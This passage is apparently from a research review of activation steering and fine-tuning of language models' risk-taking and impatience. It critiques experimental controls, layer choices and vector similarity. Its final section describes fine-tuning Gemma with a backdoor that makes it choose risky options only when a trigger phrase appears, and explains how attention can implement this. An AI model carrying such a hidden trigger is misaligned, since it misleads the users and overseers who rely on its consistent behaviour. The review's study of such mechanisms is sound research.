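For the third task, the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam", with the vector added at the final layer. Positive steering with the Markov-chain vector produced more phrases like "slightly risky" and "a minor offense", while negative steering produced more condemnation, such as "never right". Some individual completions went against the intended direction. With the certainty-equivalent vector, the model steered towards caution called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing", while the model steered towards risk called it rewarding but risky.

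### One method and several vectors

The Markov-chain method worked to some degree on all three tasks, but it may have used a different direction for each. It fits a separate vector at every layer. The vector that changed choices most came from layer 39, the one that changed ratings most came from layer 8, and the one for text came from the final layer. These vectors could in principle be the same, because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how similar they are.

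They report the correlation between the Markov-chain and certainty-equivalent vectors at the same layer, which is −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. (A correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average entry.) The two vectors supposedly represent the same attitude, but they point in largely opposite directions at layer 1 and are almost unrelated at layer 10. Even at layer 41, either vector accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other (0.64²), although both come from the same gambles and activations.

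Zhu and colleagues suggest that the layers differ because a model, like a person, perceives risk before it decides what to do. Consistent with this, each of the three vectors changed ratings most at an earlier layer than the one where it changed choices most. But the best layers for ratings range from 2 to 28, so the methods give very different locations for this perception. A better test of a shared direction would be to take one vector from one layer, add it at that layer, and measure its effects on choices, ratings and text.

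### The size of the push and the missing control

A multiplier of 900 on a vector of length one has to be judged relative to the length of the model's activations, which are long in Gemma models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths from 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model, compared with 8 to 14 on a Llama model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that the average activation length in a 46-layer Gemma model grows from about 940 at the first layer to 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. A push of 900 would be 96% of the average length at the first layer, 27% at layer 12, 5% at layer 31 and 2% at the last.

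Gemma-2-9B is smaller and its activations will have different lengths, but if they grow similarly across layers, the same multiplier makes a drastic change at layer 2 and a mild one at layer 39. That makes layers hard to compare, and could help explain why ratings moved most when steering was applied at early layers. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large multipliers at early layers of the smaller Gemma-2-2B lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by setting the strength as a fraction of each activation's length.

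Zhu and colleagues report no control with random vectors of the same length. Such a control is especially important for the choice results because the best layers, 39 and 41, are among the last four in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). After the last layer, the model's score for "A" minus its score for "B" is, apart from rescaling, (u_A − u_B)·h, where u_A and u_B are fixed lists of weights for the two letters. Adding cv to h changes this difference by c(u_A − u_B)·v, whatever the gambles are. A vector added near the end could therefore make the model prefer one letter without affecting how it weighs risk. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, leaves out the final layers because activations there are expected to reflect the answer token more than the computation behind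 it.

The published example prompt lists the gamble as option A and the sure sum as option B. Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order when they elicited preferences, but do not mention shuffling it in the steering test. If the gamble was always option A, a vector that pushed the model towards the letter A would seem to increase its appetite for risk. This mistake is more likely because they selected the best layer using the same four choices on which they report the effect. Even if each layer's vector favoured a letter at random, the best of 42 layers would probably favour A.

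*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows that steering vectors for other behaviours can encode a preference for particular answer letters. Relative to random vectors, the standardised effect of steering averaged 4.94 when the answer letters had their original meanings and about zero when those meanings were reversed. The effect was 5.49 when the model gave the answer directly instead of a letter, so the vectors also carried some meaning. Zhu and colleagues took their activations from prompts without lettered options, which makes a letter preference less likely to enter through the training data. Swapping the two options would be an easy way to settle whether their vectors have such a preference.

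The replication on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is inconclusive. The model chose the risky option with a probability of 100% in all four choices, and none of the three vectors had a noticeable effect. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A ceiling explains why positive steering could not raise the probability, but not why negative steering failed to lower it. The model may have favoured the gamble too strongly for steering to change its choice, or it may have answered "A" every time regardless of the options.

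Steering did change the ratings in the smaller model. The Markov-chain vector again had the largest effect, but here the word-list vector had a larger effect than the certainty-equivalent vector in both directions. The best layer for the Markov-chain vector was 15 of 26, more than halfway through the network, compared with 8 of 42 in the larger model.

### Appetite for risk or a lower estimate of it

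The completions suggest that steering may change how risky things seem to the model. A model that calls stealing a cable connection a minor offence has judged the act less serious, which is different from accepting a serious risk. The money gambles state their probabilities, which leaves less room for this kind of misjudgement, but a steered model could still treat an 80% chance as nearly certain.

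Comparing the steered model's decisions with its own risk estimates would show whether steering changes its appetite for risk or its perception of risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* makes this comparison for unsteered models. Its ordered logistic regression measures how strongly decisions depend on perceived risk and, separately, how cautious or bold the model is at a given risk estimate. A change in appetite would appear in the second measure. Zhu and colleagues measured risk estimates and choices on different scenarios and report them at different layers, so their results fit either explanation.

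### Steering with random controls in four other models

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) supply the missing control in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B on two standard psychological tasks. In one, the player decides how many cards to flip, and a loss card wipes out the round's winnings. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The models also answered two questionnaires, one about willingness to take specific risks and one about general personality.

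For each vector, the team measured the swing, the difference in the model's answers between adding the vector and subtracting it. They compared this with the swings from eight random directions per model, and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side.

Vectors made from descriptions of people changed the models' self-reports but not their behaviour, passing the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of the 40 behavioural tests. Some of the descriptions were about risk, such as a person who "seeks thrills and adventure", and others were broad personality profiles that didn't mention it. Zhu and colleagues' word-list vector similarly changed risk ratings but had little effect on gambles.

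Vectors from direct instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", changed both self-reports and behaviour, and passed the threshold in 11 of 16 behavioural tests. But one of the instructions also included flipping as many cards as possible, so its vector might only make the model give larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the instruction vectors' components along twelve directions for such surface cues, only 32% of the vectors' effect on behaviour remained. They may also have removed part of what represents risk-taking itself, since flipping many cards is the risky choice in this task.

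Vectors derived from the models' own decisions had the largest effect on behaviour, a median of 42 standard deviations, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other task. The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-reports. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed everything the behaviour vectors shared with the self-report vectors, at least 92% of the behavioural effect remained.

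This is a problem for the shared-direction explanation, in which one direction produces both bold choices and a bold self-description. But that explanation is about what fine-tuning does, and Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model.

They also checked how likely the steered models were to give a valid answer. Valid answers together typically had a probability of 98% in the card task but only 4% in the balloon task, so the balloon results describe how the model divides that 4% among the valid answers. Zhu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to one, which hides the same problem. A model that gave "A" 0.2% and "B" 0.1% would appear to choose A two thirds of the time.

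Two further studies suggest that the results depend on the model. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a prize that varied from 10 to 180 tokens. A risk-neutral player should switch to the gamble once the prize exceeds 100. Across this game and three unrelated tasks, steering with probes or sparse-autoencoder features worked better than prompting the model to adopt a persona, but the advantage shrank when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high stakes, and found that steering did poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama.

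### When difference-of-means vectors fail

The word-list vector's poor result on choices is not unusual for its method. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and tested each vector on 500 new prompts. On average, steering moved answers in the intended direction, but it moved them the other way on about a third of the prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

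A steering vector is the average of the difference vectors from each pair of training examples, and it is more likely to fail when those vectors point in different directions. If ten difference vectors of length one all point the same way, their average has length one and a cosine of 1 with each of them. If they are all perpendicular to one another, the average has length 0.32 (1/√10) and a cosine of only 0.32 with each. It then represents no single example well, and adding it may have an irrelevant effect or even the opposite of the intended one. Braun and colleagues found larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose difference vectors were more closely aligned.

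Poor separation between positive and negative examples also predicts that steering will fail. Braun and colleagues projected the examples onto the steering vector and computed the discriminability index d′, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. For bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2% of examples when d′ is 4 and about 31% when d′ is 1. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no link between separation and steering quality, but it measured only the size of the gap, and examples can overlap heavily despite a wide gap if their spread is even wider. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

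The number of examples also matters. Braun's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 pairs. Zhu and colleagues' word lists contain only 20 and 19 words, so their word-list vector may have had a small effect because it was poorly estimated, rather than because Gemma lacks a usable difference-of-means direction for risk.

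Even a vector that works may not be the direction the model itself uses. Braun and colleagues varied the format of the training prompts and obtained vectors for the same behaviour that steered about equally well, although their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how this can happen. For a small push v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the output (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ steer identically.

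Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. They report that pairs of vectors with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 produced similar behaviour, but so would two vectors that barely affected the model.

The problem also occurs with steering methods other than difference-of-means vectors. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

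### What steering costs

A vector that changes the target behaviour can also damage unrelated abilities. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes part of this damage to a small component of the vector that lies along directions where a slight push severely disrupts behaviour. This component typically makes up 1–5% of a difference-of-means vector's squared length, or 10–22% of its length, so a push of 900 would include roughly 90 to 200 along those directions. Removing the component made steering more robust without retraining.

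Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much general ability models lose when they are steered on seven behaviours, none of them risk attitude. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three general-ability tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then repeated the measurements at that strength on new questions.

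| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength (of 56) | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Across the selected settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The low success rate at the strictest limit may be partly due to statistical uncertainty, since Raj counted a setting as a failure unless the data could rule out a loss larger than the limit.

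Steering could pass the three tests and still weaken other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, and rose more when the push was larger relative to the activation. Zhu and colleagues report no tests of this kind, so the effect of their strongest settings on other abilities is unknown.

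Effects on multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free text. Raj's flattery vectors could increase or decrease flattery in full responses, but the hallucination vectors slightly increased how much the models made up, whether Raj added or subtracted them. A model that gambles more when it has to answer "A" or "B" might therefore not give riskier advice in free text.

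## Steering impatience

An early steering vector for impatience carried over from lettered answers to free text, but unevenly. Later work built a vector from written plans and tested it on a different task, choosing between money now and more money later.

### Early vectors for "myopia"

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including "myopic reward", or impatience. (Many papers cite this work under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.) A typical question, which Braun quotes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offers $10 now or $100 after a week. Contrastive activation addition makes two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with that of the patient answer. It then averages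 the difference between the activations at those letters across the questions. Panickssery and colleagues used 950 questions to build the myopia vector and 50 others to test it.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the impatient answer had an average probability of 49% without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 66%, and subtracting it lowered it to 44%. A written instruction to care only about immediate reward raised the probability to 81%, and the instruction and the vector together raised it to 94%.

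On questions with lettered answers, adding the vector to the 7-billion-parameter model left the probability of the impatient answer almost unchanged (75% before and 73% after), while subtracting it lowered the probability to 40%. In free text, steering in both directions changed the answers, which GPT-4 rated for short-term focus on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the vector raised the average rating from 1.65 to 4.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.20.

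Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned this smaller model on the same lettered questions. Training on the patient answers reduced the probability of the letter for the impatient answer to zero, and adding the vector barely changed that. But the vector still affected the trained model's free text, raising its score from 0.92 to 6.00, higher than the steered original model's score.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how individual questions respond to steering. The myopia questions had a weak median response and formed two clusters on either side of it. In some datasets with this pattern, steering moved one of the clusters the wrong way. Across the 40 datasets, the response often depended on which letter or word stood for the target answer, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when building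 the vectors. This could explain the two myopia clusters, if the vector works better when the impatient answer is "A" than when it is "B", or the reverse.

### A time-horizon vector from written answers

Mráz and Shenk built their vector from the text of the answers instead of using lettered answers. They used Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their main dataset has 500 questions whose answers mention time explicitly. They used 400 to build the vector and 100 to test it. For example, one question is about what to consider when developing a roadmap, with "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" as the short-term answer and "What position we want in 10 years" as the long-term answer.

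Mráz and Shenk ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer, which gave 800 examples. For each example, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answer. At each of seven layers between 24 and 48, they subtracted the mean for short-term answers from the mean for long-term answers and scaled the result to length one. A positive strength therefore pushes the model towards the long term, and a negative one towards the short term.

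As a probe, the vector correctly classified 96% of answers to the held-out questions at its best layer. It was also tested on 300 questions whose answers contain no time words. For example, one question is about the first priority when a system fails, and the two answers are to contain the spreading damage or to redesign the architecture so that the failure doesn't recur. The best accuracy on these questions was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Much, but not all, of the probe's success on the first set therefore probably depends on phrases such as "30 days" and "10 years".

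Logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best separates the two classes, reached 99% and 83.5% accuracy. Mráz and Shenk still steered with the difference-of-means vector and did not test whether the more accurate direction would steer better.

### Choices between short-term and long-term plans

In the first steering test, the model had to choose between two answers to a question, shown in random order. Mráz and Shenk added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. Steering at layer 44 affected choices the most. On the 100 held-out questions, the model chose the long-term answer 76.8% of the time without steering, 33.7% at a strength of −128 and 93.1% at +128. The gap between the two directions of steering was 59.4 percentage points on these questions and 36.5 points on the questions without time words.

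As a control, they steered with a random vector at each layer, orthogonal to the time-horizon vector and of the same length. This changed the share of long-term choices by at most 5.6 points. The comparable changes with the time-horizon vector, measured from the unsteered rate, were 43 points towards the short term and 16 towards the long term. The long-term change was smaller partly because the model already preferred long-term answers, so their share could rise by only 23 points.

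These results came from decoding that always picks the most likely next token. When Mráz and Shenk instead sampled five answers per question at random, the long-term shares at layer 44 were 40.6%, 74.3% and 91.4%. Their software could not identify a choice in 12.2% of the sampled answers at +128, compared with 6.6% without steering. The shares exclude those answers.

A strength of 128 is large. The added vector is 63% as long as a typical activation at layer 24 and 36% as long at layer 48. If it is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by about 32° at layer 24 and 20° at layer 48. Gilg and colleagues controlled choices between tasks in another model with a vector only 6% as long as an activation. Mráz and Shenk also tested smaller strengths, including ±16, which is less than 8% of the activation's length. In the money test described next, the effect grew with the strength.

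### Money now or more money later

The second test used questions about money, which were not used to build the vector. In these questions, the user is offered one sum now or another sum after a delay, and asks the model which to choose. The model's answer is therefore advice, which may differ from what it would choose for itself.

Mráz and Shenk combined eight immediate sums, from $30 to $800, with twelve delays, from one hour to ten years, and eight multipliers for the later sum (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100 times the immediate one). This gave 768 questions for each layer and strength. Using several sums at each ratio makes it less likely that a reaction to one particular amount determines the result.

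From the answers, they estimated an indifference multiplier for each delay, which is the ratio at which the model is equally ready to take the money now or wait. They placed the eight multipliers on a logarithmic scale and gave each one an interval that ends halfway to its neighbours. Since the scale starts at ln 1 = 0, the indifference multiplier m* follows from

ln m* = Σ wᵢqᵢ

where wᵢ is the width of the interval around multiplier i, and qᵢ is the share of answers at that multiplier that take the money now.

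Suppose that for a delay of one year the model takes the money now at multipliers of 1, 1.01, 1.1 and 1.5, and waits from 2 upward. Then q is 1 for the first four intervals and 0 for the rest. The four intervals run from 1 to the midpoint between 1.5 and 2 on the logarithmic scale, which is √(1.5 × 2), or about 1.73. By this measure, $100 now is worth about as much to the model as $173 in a year. If the model also took the money now in half of the questions at a multiplier of 2, half of the next interval would count too, and the result would be 2.34.

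The measure is coarse for very impatient models because no question tests a ratio between 10 and 100. A model that waits for 10 times the money but not for 5 times has a multiplier of 7.1, while a model that waits only for 100 times the money has a multiplier of 31.6.

Steering at layer 40 changed the average multiplier in both directions. The average is a geometric mean over the twelve delays, so each delay has equal weight. Dividing $1 by the multiplier gives the immediate value of a later dollar.

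| Steering strength at layer 40 | Average indifference multiplier | Immediate value of a later dollar | Share of answers that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 12 cents | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 37 cents | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 89 cents | 80.4% |

Most of the change occurred at long delays. The median ratio between the multipliers under negative and positive steering was 4.9, but at ten years it was more than 56. This figure is a lower limit because, with negative steering, the model advised taking the money now in every valid answer at ten years, even when the later sum was 100 times larger (a return of about 58% a year). Its true multiplier is therefore at least 100. With positive steering, the multiplier at ten years was just under 1.8, a return of about 6% a year, so the model still wasn't indifferent to delay.

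Random orthogonal vectors had smaller but not negligible effects, with no consistent sign. Across the seven layers, the ratio between the average multipliers at −128 and +128 ranged from 0.39 to 1.69 for the random vectors. For the time-horizon vector, it ranged from 4.55 to 14.46 and had the expected sign at every layer. The random vector with a ratio of 0.39 changed the average multiplier by a factor of about 2.6 between the two settings, in the opposite direction to the time-horizon vector. The control used one random vector per layer, so it gives only a rough idea of how much an arbitrary vector can change the multiplier.

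The two tests differ across layers in a way that the layer-40 results alone don't show. The money figures below come from the repeated runs with random sampling, in which the unsteered multiplier was 3.22.

| Layer | Gap in long-term choices on held-out questions | Money multiplier at −128 | Money multiplier at +128 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | 8.48 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 25.3 points | 10.95 | 1.46 | 7.5 |
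| 32 | 37.6 points | 15.20 | 1.10 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 37.5 points | 12.08 | 1.12 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 28.0 points | 7.84 | 1.18 | 6.6 |
| 44 | 59.4 points | 10.08 | 2.36 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 25.7 points | 15.11 | 2.09 | 7.2 |

Steering at layer 44 had by far the largest effect on choices between plans but the smallest on choices about money. Each layer has its own vector, and the one at layer 44 may contain more of what is specific to the planning questions. Mráz and Shenk do not single out any layer as best, and these results support that caution.

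The vector's transfer to money questions is the strongest evidence in this study for a shared representation of time. Advice about roadmaps and advice about payments share little besides the trade-off between sooner and later, yet one vector affected both. Mráz and Shenk did not build a second vector from the money questions, which would have let them measure how closely the two directions match.

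### Effects on travel planning

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether the vector affects the model's ability to plan. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model writes a complete itinerary for a multi-day trip, including transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. The 180 requests cover three levels of difficulty and three trip lengths. The main score was the share of commonsense checks that the itineraries passed. Stricter scores would have revealed little, because almost none of the unsteered model's plans passed every check.

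Moderate steering towards the long term at layer 40 raised the score, while steering towards the short term lowered it, as did the strongest long-term steering (+128). Mráz and Shenk suggest that steering this strong moves the activations too far from their normal range for the model to write coherently. At the same strength, only about 0.5% of answers in the money test were unreadable. Steering can spoil a long itinerary but leave an answer of a few words readable, so the money test is a poor check on whether the model still works normally.

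The improvement in travel planning at moderate strengths is harder to interpret. The random-vector controls cover the two choice tests but not travel planning, and the overall score doesn't show which additional checks the steered model passed. It is not obvious why more patience would lead to better choices of restaurants or transport. The vector may instead make the model's answers more systematic, which would help with an itinerary whether or not its time preference changed.

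### What else the vector may carry

Mráz and Shenk warn that their long-term and short-term answers differ in more than time. For example, redesigning an architecture is more abstract than containing damage, and it prevents the next failure rather than reacting to the current one. Long-term answers also tend to be less urgent and broader in scope. The vector may therefore represent a general style of answer, with time as only one part of it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the same mixed effect when they steered advice from the smaller Qwen3-4B.

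Random vectors cannot rule out abstraction as the explanation, because a random vector is almost orthogonal to an abstraction direction as well. A stricter control would be a vector built from abstract and concrete answers with the same time horizon. If that vector changed the money choices as much as the original did, abstraction would be enough to explain the effect.

The money test is some evidence against a pure abstraction effect. Receiving $200 in a year is no more abstract or preventive than receiving $100 today, so the vector probably contains something about time. But that could be an association with long time spans rather than patience. The training answers mention periods such as ten years, and a vector that made the model favour any option mentioning a long period would also favour the later payment. This effect could well grow with the delay, as the measured effect does.

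The order of the options may also have influenced the answers, since the question always names the immediate sum first. But a simple preference for the first or second option should affect answers at every delay, and most of the change occurred at long delays.

Questions about debts would help separate patience from a preference for later options. Suppose the user can pay $100 now or $150 in a year. A patient adviser would recommend paying now to save $50, while an impatient one would recommend waiting. Long-term steering should therefore make the model recommend paying now if it increases patience, and waiting if it only makes long periods more attractive.

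Risk attitude could also explain the results, because the question does not guarantee that the later money will arrive. This explanation is more plausible because steering along a risk axis can change discounting. Repeating the test with a guaranteed payment, and asking the steered model how likely the money is to arrive, would show whether the vector changes patience or confidence in the payment.

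## What fine-tuning on risky choices adds to activations

In the steering experiments, researchers chose a vector and measured how the model's behaviour changed. With fine-tuning, researchers choose the behaviour, and training changes the model to produce it. Wang and colleagues found evidence in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, that this change can amount to adding one vector.

### The risky-choice data

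The training data come from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models can describe habits they learned only from examples. Each question offers a safe option and a risky one and asks for a single letter in reply. In one question, the choice is between posting meme A, which is certain to get 100 likes, and meme B, which will get either 1,000 likes or none. The correct answer is "B" in the data for risk-taking and "A" in the data for caution.

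The risky option is randomly assigned to A or B, so a model cannot do well by favouring one letter. The questions don't identify the risky option, so the model has to work out which one it is. Randomising the letters avoids the letter problem that may affect Zhu and colleagues' steering test.

Other shortcuts remain. In the meme question, the risky option also has the largest number. The question doesn't give the odds, and meme B has the higher expected number of likes whenever its chance of success is above 10%. Choosing it may therefore reflect indifference to risk or a liking for large prizes rather than a taste for uncertainty.

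### Training a single layer

Preliminary experiments in the Gemma study used about 230 of the 288 questions for training and 58 for validation. A model with a rank-4 adapter on every layer gave the intended answer to about 97% of the validation questions, missing roughly two. An adapter on just one layer did equally well if that layer was between about 18 and 28, out of 48.

The published experiments used rank-64 adapters and a harder test. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about their own attitude to risk, a topic that never came up in training, and checked whether the answers matched the choices the models had been trained to make. An adapter on a single layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as adapters on all layers, and the best layer was near 22. In the preliminary runs, single-layer adapters had done slightly worse than all-layer ones on such questions.

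A single adapter makes the effect of training easy to isolate. Everything before it is unchanged, so for any given text, the adapted part of layer 22 receives the same input x in the original and trained models. Its outputs in the two models therefore differ by BAx, the adapter's contribution. With adapters on every layer, the later ones would receive inputs that the earlier ones had already altered.

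### From an adapter to a vector

BAx points along nearly the same line for almost all the tokens tested, whereas it would point in different directions if the adapter responded to the content of the text. Wang and colleagues computed BAx for the last 20 tokens of a training question and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. Almost all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1. The preliminary experiments gave the same result on about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage about poetry, except at the first token.

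The method itself makes an adapter's outputs somewhat similar. An adapter of rank r can only produce vectors within r dimensions, so by the 1/√d rule, random outputs would typically have cosines of about 0.13 for rank 64 and 0.5 for rank 4. Cosines near 1 are far above both. For rank 1, BAx is always a multiple of the same column, so cosines near 1 would be inevitable. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the trained behaviour in Gemma 2 9B with a rank-1 adapter on one layer, so its results support only limited conclusions about constancy.

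A high cosine also doesn't mean that the adapter adds the same vector at every token. Cosine ignores length, so the adapter could add a long vector at one token and a short one at the next. The published figures use absolute values, so two exactly opposite vectors count as a perfect match. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the adapter as adding a vector that lies along a single direction but may depend on the context. The preliminary cosines were close to +1, so the sign did not change within the passage about poetry.

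To extract one steering vector, the team scaled the vectors from 20 tokens to length one and averaged them. They then set the result's length to the average projection of the adapter's output onto that direction. Averaging loses little when the vectors are this similar. If every pair had a cosine of 0.95, the average would have a cosine of about 0.98 with each vector.

In the preliminary experiments, the team then added this vector to the original model at each layer in turn and measured the gap between its scores for the risky and the safe answer. They used four sets of ten questions:

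- validation questions in the training format
- choices between a risky and a safe option in a different format
- questions about the model's own attitude to risk
- the same questions reworded to leave out "you"

Steering affected all four sets at roughly the same layers. It also changed choices in a different format, which is some evidence that the vector represents more than a habit tied to the training format. Leaving out "you" made little difference, so the model's self-description probably doesn't depend on a separate mechanism. However, the evidence is thin because the team kept only the largest shift in the expected direction for each layer, over a range of strengths. A random vector would also produce some shift under this procedure, and the comparison did not include one.

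### The words closest to the vector

Researchers can compare a steering vector with the weights that score each possible next token to see which tokens the vector would favour if later layers did not change its effect. For the model trained to be safe, the closest tokens in the preliminary experiments included "cautious", "limiting", "reduction" and the Chinese for "to lower". The most opposed tokens included "thrilling", "exhilarating" and "thrill".

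The cosines are small, at most 0.10. Gemma 3 12B's activations hold 3,840 numbers, so a random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with any one token. But the model has about 262,000 tokens, and the closest of them would reach about 0.07 by chance. The evidence therefore comes from the words' meanings, since a random vector would be unlikely to be closest to so many related words. Wang and colleagues checked the ten closest tokens by hand for layers 20 to 29. Many were related to risk or safety, and their share fell at roughly the layers where the adapters worked less well.

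The words also suggest that the safe vector may partly mean "less". In its published list, six of the ten tokens mean "less", "lower" or "reduction" in various languages, and only two are about caution. In the preliminary list, the most opposed tokens include the German for "higher" and "overflowing" alongside the words for thrills. The safe option in the meme question offers the smaller prize, and if that is typical of the data, training may have added this meaning. The two meanings are hard to separate by looking at words, because people often speak of reducing risk. A better test would be to ask the steered model to estimate quantities unrelated to risk, such as the attendance at a concert. Lower estimates under safe steering would show that the vector carries a sense of amount.

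### A second vector that works as well

The team also trained a vector directly, without an adapter. They froze the model, added the vector to the output of one layer's feed-forward block at the last token before the answer, and adjusted only the vector until the model made the desired choices. In the preliminary experiments, the trained vector at layer 22 had higher validation accuracy than the adapter at the same layer. In the published tests of self-description, trained vectors did at least as well as adapters.

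The trained vector and the one extracted from the adapter have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, so each accounts for about a quarter of the other's squared length. The trained vector's closest tokens are also harder to interpret. They include the Chinese for "to lower" again, but also "titleImageUrl", a fragment of web code. The most opposed tokens include "intoxicating" and "zest", but also "postage".

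A cosine of 0.5 is about thirty times the chance level, so the two vectors have something in common. Possibly only the common part affects the answers, and the rest is inert. Training could easily leave an inert part behind. In the published runs, Wang and colleagues started from a random vector of length one and didn't use weight decay, which gradually shrinks values that don't help with the task. Any part of the starting vector with no effect on the answers would therefore remain in the finished one. This leftover part could explain a cosine as low as 0.5 only if the finished vector was still short, because an inert part of length one barely changes the direction of a vector of length ten.

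Venkatesh and Kurapath tested how much they could add to a steering vector without changing its effect. They built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, and added random orthogonal vectors of length one to them. The average standardised change in the measured trait was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. This is consistent with a large space of directions that have little effect on the trait, but they did not scale the steering vectors to length one, so the added vectors may have been short by comparison.

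Alternatively, the two vectors may change the model's choices in partly different ways. The adapter acts on every token, including those that describe the options, while the trained vector acts only on the last token. The best vector for changing how the model represents an option may not be the best for changing its final decision. One could test this by splitting the trained vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to the extracted vector and adding each part alone. If the perpendicular part also made the model cautious, there would be at least two ways to make it cautious.

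The team found stronger evidence for multiple solutions on another task. They trained Gemma on inputs and outputs of a simple function, such as division by four, hidden behind a random six-letter name, and tested whether it could describe the function. Vectors from five training runs with different random starting points had low cosines with one another. The vectors also had very low cosines with the obvious candidate, the average activation on the function's real name minus that on its code name. Steering with this difference in early layers also worked well.

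These results make it hard to say that fine-tuning finds a single risk direction. If the shared-direction explanation is right, the shift from training should closely match a risk direction that researchers found without the trained model. Wang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for functions, where the match was poor. For risk, they compared the shift only with individual words. If many vectors can produce the same behaviour, a low cosine between two of them doesn't show that the model has two separate concepts of risk. It would be better to compare the vectors' effects on the activations of later layers, which should be similar if the vectors act through the same concept.

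### How one vector can respond to a trigger

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to take risks only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, which is called a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the phrase was present and the safe one otherwise. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind was close to 100%, even when they changed the model only by adding one vector at the last token, whether or not the phrase was present.

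Attention offers a way for this to happen. At each layer, the last token produces a list of numbers called a query, and every token produces a key and a value. Leaving out a fixed scaling factor, the last token gives token j the weight

exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

and brings in the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Adding a vector to the last token changes its query q, and so changes which tokens it draws on.

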